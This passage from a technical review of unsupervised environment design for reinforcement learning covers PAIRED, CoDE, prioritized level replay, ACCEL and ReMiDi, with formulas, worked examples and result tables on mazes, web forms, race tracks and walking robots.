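
An obvious remedy is to strengthen the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried giving that role to whichever agent did best on the current level, chosen from either a larger population or just two agents. Both versions still beat randomization and worst-case training on the hard mazes, but neither did as well as PAIRED with a fixed antagonist. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to lost coordination between the generator and an antagonist whose identity keeps changing, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

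### Websites as levels

The two-agent version worked much better on websites. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained agents to fill in forms. The agent receives an instruction, such as the destination and date of a flight, and must enter each item in the right field. It receives part of its reward for each correct field, then another 1 for completing the task or −1 for failing. Every step carries a small penalty.

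The generator assembles the site from 40 ready-made parts, including text boxes, menus and banners. Of these, 26 belong to the task and the other 14 are distractions. Ready-made parts prevent one kind of defective level. A generator that placed labels and boxes freely could put "First Name" above a box meant for a username, and the agent could not know what to enter.

The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. Early in training, both agents scored about equally badly, so the difference between them carried little information. Gur and colleagues replaced it with a flexible score that treats the better agent as the antagonist:

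$$\max\{R^A, R^P\} - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P)$$

This expression equals half the absolute difference between the two returns. It is positive whenever either agent does better, so the weaker agent always has a stronger one to catch up with. But it is still zero when both fail equally, so it does not solve the problem of shared failures.

They dealt with that problem separately, by tying the size of the website to the agents' success. At each step the generator can add a part or skip. An extra training term makes skipping more likely when the better agent's reward is negative and less likely when it is positive. With both changes, agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on some of the easiest test tasks.

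The 2022 version, called CoDE, makes the rule explicit. If the best agent's return is above an upper threshold, the generator earns a bonus proportional to the number of parts it used. If the return is below a lower threshold, the generator pays a penalty of the same size. Gur and colleagues tested the trained agents on five kinds of website that they had not seen in training, using two agents for both methods:

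| Test website | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% |
| Address form | 8% | 98% |
| Payment form | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% |

The difficulty rule accounts for much of this gain. It was enough on its own for simpler tasks such as the payment form, but harder tasks also needed the improved regret score. The rule works because websites with more parts are usually harder, and Gur and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no such measure of difficulty. The rule also reintroduces hand-chosen thresholds, which Dennis and colleagues had criticised in POET.

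The rule would be counterproductive in a search for failures, because CoDE penalises the generator for building a large website that both agents fail to complete. All of the generated websites were solvable, so such a failure would be avoidable and worth reporting.

### Faults of the learned generator and their repair

Even with a capable antagonist, the generator has a difficult learning problem. In the mazes, it makes about 50 choices and then receives a single reward, which doesn't show which walls mattered. Both agents also keep changing, so a maze that gave a high reward earlier may soon give none.

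Jiang and colleagues saw the consequences when they applied PAIRED to a simulated racing car. The generator, which places up to 12 points to define a closed track, found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks became simpler as training went on. Training on them left the protagonist driving badly even on easy tracks. Agents trained on random tracks did better on copies of real Formula One circuits. In mazes, prioritized level replay (PLR), which trains agents on the highest-scoring of many random levels, outperformed PAIRED with less than a tenth of the training.

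Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, examined and tried to repair two faults. One is a loss of variety, because the generator settles early on a narrow set of levels, which in the maze experiments were nearly empty grids. The other is the imbalance on the race track. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

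The round tracks show that an excellent test level can be useless for training. They expose a basic failure that a similar agent avoids, but the protagonist kept failing on them during training, and the generator kept earning its reward by building more.

To restore variety, Mediratta and colleagues gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out. To help the protagonist catch up, they penalized it for choosing actions with different probabilities from the antagonist's, so that it partly copies the stronger agent. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist. The table gives the average share of 12 test mazes solved after training with each of two wall budgets, and the average return on 20 Formula One tracks.

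| Training method | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0 to 60 walls | Race tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| One-way copying | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way copying | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| Bonus and one-way copying | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Bonus and two-way copying | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Replay-based comparison | 0.64 | 0.61 | 531 |

For the 25-wall mazes and the race tracks, the comparison method in the last row is a refined form of PLR. For the other mazes, it is ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to stored levels.

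The entropy bonus helped in all three settings. Copying was less dependable, and the best combination was different in each setting. In the 25-wall mazes, copying without the bonus reduced the success rate. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that two-way copying was unnecessary there because the agents were already about equally good.

Some of the improvement may reflect a weak PAIRED baseline. It followed the settings of Jiang and colleagues and had no entropy bonus, whereas Dennis and colleagues had used one for the generator in their original tests on new mazes. Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings using three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 race tracks. That could exaggerate small differences, but it can hardly explain a rise from 26 to 641.

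In another experiment, they replaced the learned generator with random edits to stored levels, as in ACCEL, but chose among the levels by the difference between the two agents' returns. This version solved 0.50 of the test mazes, against 0.61 for ACCEL, which scores levels using a single agent's value estimates. With one-way copying added, the two-agent version reached 0.79, against 0.75 for ACCEL. That lead is small, especially since ACCEL's result differed by 0.14 between the two comparisons.

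None of these repairs helps when both agents fail on a solvable level. Copying could make such failures more common, because it makes the agents more alike and so more likely to share a weakness. Mediratta and colleagues report the agents' returns and the complexity of the levels, but not how often both agents failed on solvable levels.

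## Replaying and editing hard levels: PLR and ACCEL, 2020 to 2022

PAIRED's generator has to learn to build useful levels while both agents keep changing, and it adapts slowly. Prioritized level replay (PLR) avoids this problem by not using a learned generator. It draws levels at random, records how the agent does on each, and replays those that seem most useful. ACCEL, which followed in 2022, also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. Both methods are simpler than PAIRED because they train a single agent without an antagonist, but they have to judge each level from that agent's own results, which cannot always show whether a failure was avoidable.

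### How PLR chooses the next level

*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) is a method for video games and similar environments in which a program builds each level from a number called a seed. PLR can be used without knowing how the program works, as long as a level can be rebuilt from its seed. At the start of each episode, it either draws a new level or replays one the agent has already seen. If the set of training levels is limited, the chance of a replay equals the fraction of levels seen so far. For example, when the agent has seen 50 of 200 levels, the chance is one in four.

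After each episode, PLR scores the level by how wrong the agent's value estimates were. The score is built from the temporal-difference error at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t and $V(s_t)$ is the return the agent predicts from its situation at that step. The error is positive if the step turned out better than predicted and negative if it turned out worse. From each step, PLR adds up the errors to the end of the episode, giving later ones less weight:

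$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. PLR then averages the absolute values of these sums over the episode's T steps:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left|A_t\right|$$

Jiang and colleagues expected large errors on levels at the limit of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On a level far beyond its ability, the agent fails every time and learns to predict failure, so its errors are small. As the agent improves, harder levels produce large errors, so the score should lead it from easier levels to harder ones without anyone labeling their difficulty. Of the four example mazes, only the corridor would keep a high score.

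PLR uses the ranking of the scores, not their size, to set the replay probabilities:

$$P_S(i) = \frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}$$

A smaller temperature β concentrates replays on the top-ranked levels. But each score reflects the agent as it was when it last played the level, so scores go out of date. PLR therefore adds a staleness term, which favours levels the agent has not played for a long time:

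$$P_C(i) = \frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

Here c is the number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level i. The staleness coefficient ρ sets the balance between the two terms:

$$P_{\text{replay}}(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,P_C(i)$$

The table below gives an example in which β and ρ are both 0.3 and small prediction errors give the other three mazes low but unequal scores.

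| Maze | Score | Episodes since last play | Share by score | Share by staleness | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.50 | 5 | 88.1% | 5% | 63.2% |
| Open room | 0.04 | 15 | 8.7% | 15% | 10.6% |
| Long maze | 0.03 | 30 | 2.3% | 30% | 10.6% |
| Walled-off maze | 0.02 | 50 | 0.9% | 50% | 15.6% |

The corridor gets most of the replays. The walled-off maze comes second only because the agent has not played it for 50 episodes, and a single replay would reset that count. The long maze is worth replaying occasionally because the agent may reach the goal as it improves. Replays of the walled-off maze are wasted, but PLR cannot distinguish the two mazes while the agent fails both.

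If the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps a buffer of fixed size. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability if the new level has a higher score.

### Results on video games

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. For the easy version of each game, they trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps, in ten runs per game, and tested them on new levels. They compared PLR with uniform sampling, which picks training levels with equal probability, and with UCB-DrAC, which alters the images the agent sees during training. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), gives the full results for the hard version, with 200 million training steps and five runs per game. The table shows average test returns as a percentage of those under uniform sampling.

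| Training method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| UCB-DrAC | 129.8% | 126.6% |
| PLR | 128.3% | 135.0% |
| PLR and UCB-DrAC | 176.4% | 182.9% |

A few games account for much of these gains. In the easy version, PLR almost tripled the return in BigFish, from 3.7 to 10.9. Without that game, its average improvement would be about 17%. The median improvement across all 16 games is about 9%. A sixfold rise in Dodgeball accounts for about two-fifths of the gain from combining PLR with UCB-DrAC. Still, PLR's improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 easy games.

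Jiang reports that choosing levels by score alone, or by staleness alone, gave considerably worse results than uniform sampling. With β set to 0.1, as in the Procgen experiments, the top-ranked level gets about 99.9% of the probability assigned by score, so without the staleness term PLR would rarely replay the other levels and update their scores.

Another experiment used mazes of known difficulty but did not give PLR that information. As training went on, PLR sampled harder mazes more often, as the hypothesis predicted. On the easier of two sets of mazes with blocked passages, agents trained with PLR reached an average test return of 0.85, against 0.53 with uniform sampling. On the harder set, PLR found no useful order for roughly the first 4,000 policy updates. It then shifted towards harder mazes, and its agents, trained on 6,000 levels, eventually outperformed agents trained by sampling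 uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels. These comparisons used only three training runs per method.

PLR's basic design has lasted. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes the same buffer and staleness factor, with the one-step error $\delta_t$ as a simple choice of score. Jiang's thesis reports that this score also worked well on Procgen, though slightly less well than the longer sum.

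### Two scores that stand in for regret

PLR's original score measures surprise rather than regret. Suppose the agent enters the walled-off maze, takes it for an ordinary one and predicts a return of 0.6. It then earns 0, and the large error gives the maze a high score although its regret is zero. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues replaced this score with two others, in the paper that also tested PAIRED on race tracks.

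Positive value loss uses the same sums $A_t$ but counts only those above zero, where the agent did better than it had predicted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(A_t,\,0)$$

If the agent sometimes does better than it predicts, its usual behaviour probably falls short of what is possible. Samvelyan notes a weakness in this score, which is that it depends on the agent's current policy, and that policy may be poor. An agent that always takes a slow route will predict its low return correctly, so its positive value loss will be zero even if a much faster route exists.

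Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the agent's predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return it has achieved on that level at any point in training:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

In effect, the agent's best past attempt takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. The slow agent now gets a positive score if it has ever taken the fast route, even by accident. Where rewards arrive throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues use only the prediction at the start, so the score is $R_{\max} - V(s_0)$.

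The next table shows the three scores for the example mazes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the agent makes one prediction per episode, equal to its average return on the maze unless the table gives another value. The scores are averages over many episodes.

| Maze | Exact regret | PLR's original score | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
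| Long maze, never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long maze, solved once long ago | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Walled-off maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walled-off maze, predicted return 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Both new scores correct the error in the last row. MaxMC also records the agent's earlier success in the long maze, so it treats the present failure as avoidable. But all three scores are zero if the agent has never reached the goal, although regret is then at its highest. PAIRED's estimate is also zero when both agents fail. Like PAIRED, MaxMC is unreliable in environments that involve chance, because one lucky episode can raise $R_{\max}$ above what any policy could achieve on average. Later researchers found that, in practice, these scores follow the agent's success rate more closely than its regret.

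### Why robust PLR trains only on replayed levels

The second change in the 2021 paper is that the agent learns only from replays. In the original PLR, it learns from every episode. In the revised version, robust PLR, it plays each new level only so that the program can score it. If half of all episodes are replays, the agent learns from half of its experience.

Jiang and colleagues' theory of dual curriculum design describes training as a game between an agent and two teachers: a generator that makes new levels and a curator that chooses among existing ones. Domain randomization has a random generator and no curator. PLR adds a curator that favors levels with high regret. PAIRED has no curator, but its generator is trained to make levels with high regret. The theory also led to a new combination, REPAIRED, in which PAIRED's generator supplies the levels and each of PAIRED's two agents has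 its own curator.

In the original PLR, the agent adapts to a mixture of replayed and random levels. Let q be the share of its training that comes from replayed levels, and suppose that returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1 - q)$$

The proof compares the mixture with replayed levels alone. Removing the random levels changes the average return of any policy by at most $(1-q)(B^+-B^-)$. The bound has a factor of 2 because the agent's policy could lose that much while a rival policy gains as much. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half of the training is on random levels, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. If all training is on replayed levels, the bound is 0 and the agent follows a minimax regret policy.

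Their proof includes an example of how random levels can do harm, and the following table adds numbers to it. The example has two special levels, A and B, and a very large number of ordinary ones.

| Policy | Level A | Level B | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise favouring A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Compromise favouring B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

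An agent that chooses at random between the two specialist policies earns 0.5 on average in levels A and B, so its regret there is 0.5. No policy can do better in the worst case. An agent that chooses between the two compromise policies earns 0.3 in levels A and B, a regret of 0.7. If half of the training is on A and B and half is on random levels, nearly all of which are ordinary, the specialists average 0.25 and the compromises 0.3, so training favours the compromises. If the agent trains only on A and B, the specialists average 0.5 and training favours them.

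This guarantee, like PAIRED's, holds only at an equilibrium, which training may never reach. It also assumes that the curator picks the levels with the highest true regret of all possible levels. The actual curator uses approximate scores and can choose only among levels the generator has produced. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends entirely on its generator.

### Mazes and race tracks

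The 2021 experiments compared all of these methods in mazes with at most 25 walls and in a car-racing simulator, with ten training runs each. The table shows the average score over eight unfamiliar mazes, where 1 is perfect, and the average return on copies of 20 Formula One circuits.

| Training method | Mazes | Race tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case generator | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
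| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

The original PLR could use the new scores in this comparison, so the last two rows mainly show the effect of not training on new levels. On the race tracks, the effect is large and statistically significant, even though robust PLR made half as many policy updates. In the mazes, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is within the margin of error. The difference became significant only when robust PLR trained for twice as long, to match the original's number of updates, and reached 0.7.

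On the race tracks, robust PLR also beat AttentionAgent, a driving agent with a more elaborate neural network, and used less than 0.25% as many training steps. AttentionAgent averaged 477, but the researchers had only one trained copy of it to test. In the mazes, selecting levels worked better than using a learned generator and took less time. Training for 250 million steps took about 100 hours with PLR, 160 hours with PAIRED and 40 hours with domain randomization.

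Jiang and colleagues first ran their experiments with 50 walls, the number Dennis and colleagues had given PAIRED. Domain randomization then did better than PAIRED, and after about 500 million steps its agents succeeded in nearly every attempt on most of the test mazes. According to Jiang and colleagues, the original comparison had limited domain randomization to 25 walls, so PAIRED's lead came partly from denser mazes. Random wall placement will almost never produce Four Rooms, but training on dense enough random walls seems to be able to teach an agent to navigate it.

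### How ACCEL edits levels

PLR replays good levels but draws every new one at random, and as the agent improves, fewer draws are hard enough to teach it anything. To address this, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes new levels by editing existing ones. The idea came from evolutionary methods such as POET. ACCEL keeps robust PLR's buffer and trains one agent for all levels, whereas POET trains a separate agent for each.

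In the mazes, ACCEL begins with empty rooms and works as follows:

1. In about 20% of rounds, the generator makes a new level. The agent plays it without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its positive value loss is high enough.
2. In the other rounds, ACCEL selects stored levels in the same way as PLR, and the agent trains on them.
3. ACCEL copies some of the replayed levels and makes five random edits to each copy. An edit adds a wall, removes one or moves the goal.
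4. The agent plays the edited copies, again without learning from them.
5. ACCEL scores the copies and stores those that score high enough, while the originals remain candidates for the buffer with updated scores.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL edits the replayed levels that the agent now solves with little estimated regret. The agent has little more to learn from these levels, but a few extra walls may make them hard again. Over many rounds, the edits can turn an empty room into a complex maze without any single step being far beyond the agent's ability. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits. Agents from all stages of training could solve generation 27, but only agents from the later stages did well on generation 63.

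ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This is plausible for a walking course, where an edit might make a stump slightly taller. It is less reliable in a maze, where one wall can block the only route to the goal and reduce regret from 1 to 0. ACCEL tolerates such drops because it scores each edited copy before storing it and keeps the original when an edit goes wrong.

### Results in mazes

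Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on 12 unfamiliar mazes and six kinds of walking course. The walking agents trained on courses with eight adjustable parameters, such as stump height and gap width. The researchers ran one version of ACCEL that began with simple levels and another that began with the same random levels as PLR.

| Training method | Mazes solved | Average return on walking courses |
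|---|---|---|
| Worst-case generator | 5% | −6.3 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −2.9 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61.1 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 102.5 |
| ACCEL, random start | 88% | 140.9 |
| ACCEL, simple start | 90% | 202.8 |

The maze results for PAIRED and the worst-case generator come from the 2021 experiments with 25 walls. The other methods could use up to 60 walls, so only their rows are directly comparable with each other. ACCEL's lead over robust PLR in the mazes is statistically significant, though each method had only five training runs. Mediratta and colleagues later ran ACCEL and got a lower success rate, so the original figures may be somewhat high.

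The agents trained on 15×15 grids but were also tested on 51×51-tile mazes. ACCEL's agents reached the goal in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's in 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, which leads to the goal in any maze whose walls are all connected. In 101×101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to about 8% and robust PLR's to 4%.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested whether editing was responsible for the improvement. In shorter training runs, ACCEL, which edits levels at random, solved 79% of the test mazes. When they replaced the edited levels with an equal number of new random ones, the figure fell to 58%. They also used reinforcement learning to train an editor to make changes that raised the score, and this version solved 74%. The learned editor was no better than random edits, much as PAIRED's learned generator had been no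 better than random levels.

Editing can also reduce variety, because successful levels fill the buffer with their descendants. In a small test environment with lava, the researchers compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no new random levels with a buffer of 10,000 levels that did. In the smaller buffer, descendants of ten original levels made up a larger share of the top-scoring levels, and the agent did worse in tests. A search for failures would face the same problem, since a hundred variants of one maze may all expose the same weakness.

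### Walking courses and the comparison with POET

Starting with simple levels made little difference in the mazes but helped the walking robot a lot. Many random courses are too hard for an untrained robot, which learns to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. On the standard hard course, ACCEL starting from simple levels scored an average of 236, compared with 82.6 for robust PLR. An agent trained only on that course for a billion steps scored 239, so ACCEL's agents did almost as well despite training on a wide range of courses.

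To compare ACCEL more closely with POET, Parker-Holder and colleagues used the five course parameters from POET's experiments. They also used POET's definition of an extremely challenging course, which must combine tall stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. The share of such courses in ACCEL's buffer grew throughout training. Unlike POET, ACCEL has no rule that favours unusual courses, so this growth came only from selecting levels with high scores.

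The buffer can contain courses that the agent cannot finish. On newly generated courses in the "extremely challenging" category, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 1% for robust PLR. The researchers also recreated the settings of six extremely challenging courses that POET had made and solved. ACCEL's agents succeeded in between 0% and 12% of attempts on each, or about 3% on average. This test was harder than the one POET's agents had passed, because each POET agent had solved one fixed course, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random course with the same settings on every attempt.

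ACCEL needs only one graphics processor and trains a single agent that copes fairly well with many courses, whereas POET produces very hard courses and a specialist agent for each. In the experiment with eight parameters, ACCEL used about 2 billion training steps. Parker-Holder and colleagues give this as less than 0.5% of POET's total in the main text but less than 0.05% in the introduction, so the exact reduction is unclear.

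### What happens to unsolvable levels

Random sampling and random editing both produce unsolvable levels, and neither PLR nor ACCEL checks for them before the agent plays. Only the score keeps them out of the buffer. Jiang and colleagues note that exact regret is zero on unsolvable levels, so it would exclude them reliably. The scores used in its place exclude them more or less well depending on the score and the environment's rewards.

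MaxMC is reliable in the mazes. The agent can never earn a reward in a maze whose goal is walled off, so $R_{\max}$ stays at 0 and the score can be positive only if the agent predicts a negative return. Positive value loss can give an unsolvable maze a positive score because it considers each step separately. If the agent turns a corner, sees a promising passage and raises its prediction, that increase can add to the score. If the passage turns out to be a dead end many steps later, the drop in its prediction counts for less because it is further away.

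The walking courses are harder to filter because the robot earns reward for any forward movement. If a course ends in a gap no robot could cross, the robot may still get further than predicted, and the course will then receive a good score. The robot can learn from the part before the gap, so the course can be useful for training, but it can't test whether the robot is able to finish.

MaxMC does not distinguish a solvable level that the agent has never solved from an unsolvable one. When the agent first plays a new maze and fails, $R_{\max}$ is 0, so MaxMC gives the maze no positive score and a full buffer will usually reject it. This is reasonable for training, because the agent would learn little from repeated failure and similar mazes will appear again when it is more skilled.

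In a search for failures, the same rule would discard some of the most important ones. The buffer would still contain good evidence of failures on mazes that the agent once solved. If the finished agent cannot solve a maze with a high MaxMC score, its earlier success proves that the failure was avoidable. To find avoidable failures on mazes that the agent has never solved, developers need a stronger agent or a separate program that checks for a route to the goal.

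## What exact regret guarantees and where it stalls, 2022 to 2025

PLR and ACCEL only estimate regret, so when they fail it is hard to tell whether the problem is the estimate or regret itself. Researchers can separate the two by computing regret exactly, which is possible in small mazes, or by assuming in a proof that the generator has access to exact regret. Training with exact regret makes an agent robust if the agent can observe everything that matters in a level. If something important is hidden, training can get stuck on levels where the agent has nothing left to learn, or it can skew the agent's estimate of how often rare conditions occur.

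### What the guarantee covers

Let W be the smallest largest regret that any policy can achieve:

$$W = \min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\,\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

At equilibrium, the agent's regret is at most W on every level, so a smaller W gives a stronger guarantee. If a single policy can do as well as possible on every level, W is 0 and the agent must be optimal everywhere. Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in a small test with six one-step levels that each looked different to the agent. An agent trained with exact regret reached zero regret on all six.

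If no such policy exists, W is above zero and the guarantee is only an upper bound on regret. Two policies with the same largest regret then count as equally good, even if one does far better on most levels. The generator also has no incentive to propose levels where regret is below the bound, so the agent may never practise them.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that PAIRED is unlikely to reach the equilibrium its guarantee depends on, because the proof treats the game as a finite table of policies while the real players are neural networks. The paper's method, NCC, replaces the level-building network with a fixed list of levels and a probability for each. Before every update of the agent, NCC scores all the levels and shifts probability towards those with high scores. It also gives this level distribution an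 entropy bonus and lets it learn much faster than the agent.

With regret as the score, Monette and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where neither side can gain much by a small change. This is weaker than a full equilibrium, since a large change might still help, and it covers only the levels on the list. Their experiments relaxed some of the proof's assumptions and introduced a score based on learnability. So although their method, NCC, beat earlier methods in two of three environments, this result does not test exact regret.

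### How T-mazes crowd out ordinary mazes

In the pair of T-mazes described earlier, the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1, but the agent cannot tell which is which. Suppose it turns left with probability q:

- In the left-goal maze its average return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so its regret is 2 − 2q.
- In the right-goal maze its average return is 1 − 2q, so its regret is 2q.

The two regrets add to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q is one half. The best policy therefore turns each way half the time and keeps a regret of 1 in both mazes, however long it trains.

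Now add ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Regret there cannot exceed 0.9.

| Policy | Left-goal T-maze | Right-goal T-maze | Ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left, solve ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn at random, fail ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | **1** |
| Turn at random, solve ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

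Minimax regret does not distinguish the last two policies, although one is plainly better, and training will not lead from the worse to the better. At least one T-maze always has a regret of 1 or more, so a generator that maximizes exact regret never generates an ordinary maze. It ends up generating the two T-mazes equally often, because if it favoured one, the agent could gain by turning the correct way for that maze more often. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

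Short statements of the guarantee can leave out an assumption. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes an agent at equilibrium as able to solve all solvable levels, given certain conditions on the rewards. The original theorem by Dennis and colleagues assumes that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level. The T-mazes do not meet this assumption, because each is solvable but no policy reliably solves both.

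A search for failures would stall in the same way. If a finished agent turns at random in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze, a search for the highest exact regret returns only T-mazes. The agent's developers would see only failures that no retraining could remove and would miss the avoidable ones in ordinary mazes.

### Refining minimax regret in rounds

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It begins with an ordinary minimax regret policy and then improves it in rounds:

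1. Remove from the generator's choices every level that it proposed at equilibrium in earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation that it can meet on those levels. A situation here means a whole history of observations and actions.
3. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret on the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

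In the example, the first stage fixes the agent's policy in the T-mazes as random turning. Only ordinary mazes remain in the next stage, so the generator proposes those with regret up to 0.9, and the agent learns to solve them.

Their theorem states that the policy remains a minimax regret policy after every round. Its regret on the removed levels does not change, and its largest regret on the other levels never rises. This holds because the agent can always keep its previous policy, so the best policy it can find in a new round is at least as good. The theorem does not guarantee the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels, because behaviour fixed in an early round may be wrong for a later level that begins with the same observations.

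A simpler rule would minimize regret afresh in every situation, but it can lose the original guarantee. In one of their examples, the agent is in level A or level B, sees a signal that is correct 99% of the time, and bets $100 on which level it is in. If it always follows the signal, it wins $98 on average in either level, so its regret is $2. But after the signal appears, both levels are still possible, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200. An agent that minimizes its largest regret from that point on will toss a coin to choose its bet. It then wins nothing on average, which raises its regret over the whole game to $100.

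### ReMiDi, its results and its cost

The ReMiDi algorithm (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) carries out these rounds. In practice, it runs robust PLR for a fixed period, 1,000 replays in the mazes, and then opens a new buffer. Before it stores a level in the new buffer, it repeats the agent's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the whole episode matches one on an earlier level, ReMiDi rejects the new level. If only part of it matches, the agent trains on the part that differs.

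Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR using exact regret, which they computed in the mazes with a shortest-path program. In the first experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR soon trained its agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to training on ordinary mazes, and its agent did better. In the second experiment, half of the levels blindfolded the agent. Robust PLR trained its agent almost entirely on these levels, but the agent still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's agent did.

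A third experiment gives the agent 64 levers, one of them correct. When the agent can see which one is correct, it earns 1 for choosing it and −1 for choosing any other, so its regret is at most 2. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are ten times as large and guessing earns about −9.7 on average, which leaves an irreducible regret of about 19.7. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on cases where the answer was hidden. Robust PLR and ReMiDi both minimized their agents' largest regret, and in the hidden cases both found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts, as expected from guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent was always right, while robust PLR's agent was still effectively guessing.

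The last test used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk while disturbances altered its actions, and on others it had to guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows average returns for ordinary walking over ten training runs.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Worst-case selection | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
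| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed the environments to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy can do well everywhere, and the usual scores are too inaccurate to keep training focused on the levels with the highest true regret. They expect the problem to grow as scores improve and environments become more complex.

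In theory, ReMiDi has to find a new equilibrium in every round and could need as many rounds as there are levels, but in practice it used two to four buffers. The comparison with earlier levels is harder to scale. It works in these experiments because the same actions always produce the same observations. In environments with randomness, ReMiDi would need a learned model of which histories the earlier levels could have produced. It also trains a single network without revisiting earlier buffers, so nothing ensures that the agent keeps its old behaviour.

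### When hard levels distort the agent's beliefs

Hidden features cause a different problem when they occur with a known frequency in real use. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. The car cannot see the ice, so its best speed depends on how common ice is. A generator that favours icy roads because they are difficult may teach the car to expect ice everywhere and drive very slowly even in fair weather. The paper calls this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. It changes the best policy only if the agent cannot work out the hidden feature from what it has already seen.

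The first test of this was a choice between two fruits. Choosing the apple earns 3 if it is the right fruit for that level, and choosing the banana earns 10 if it is. The apple is right on 70% of levels and the banana on the rest, but the agent cannot see which is right. Always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is right on more than 10/13, or about 77%, of levels.

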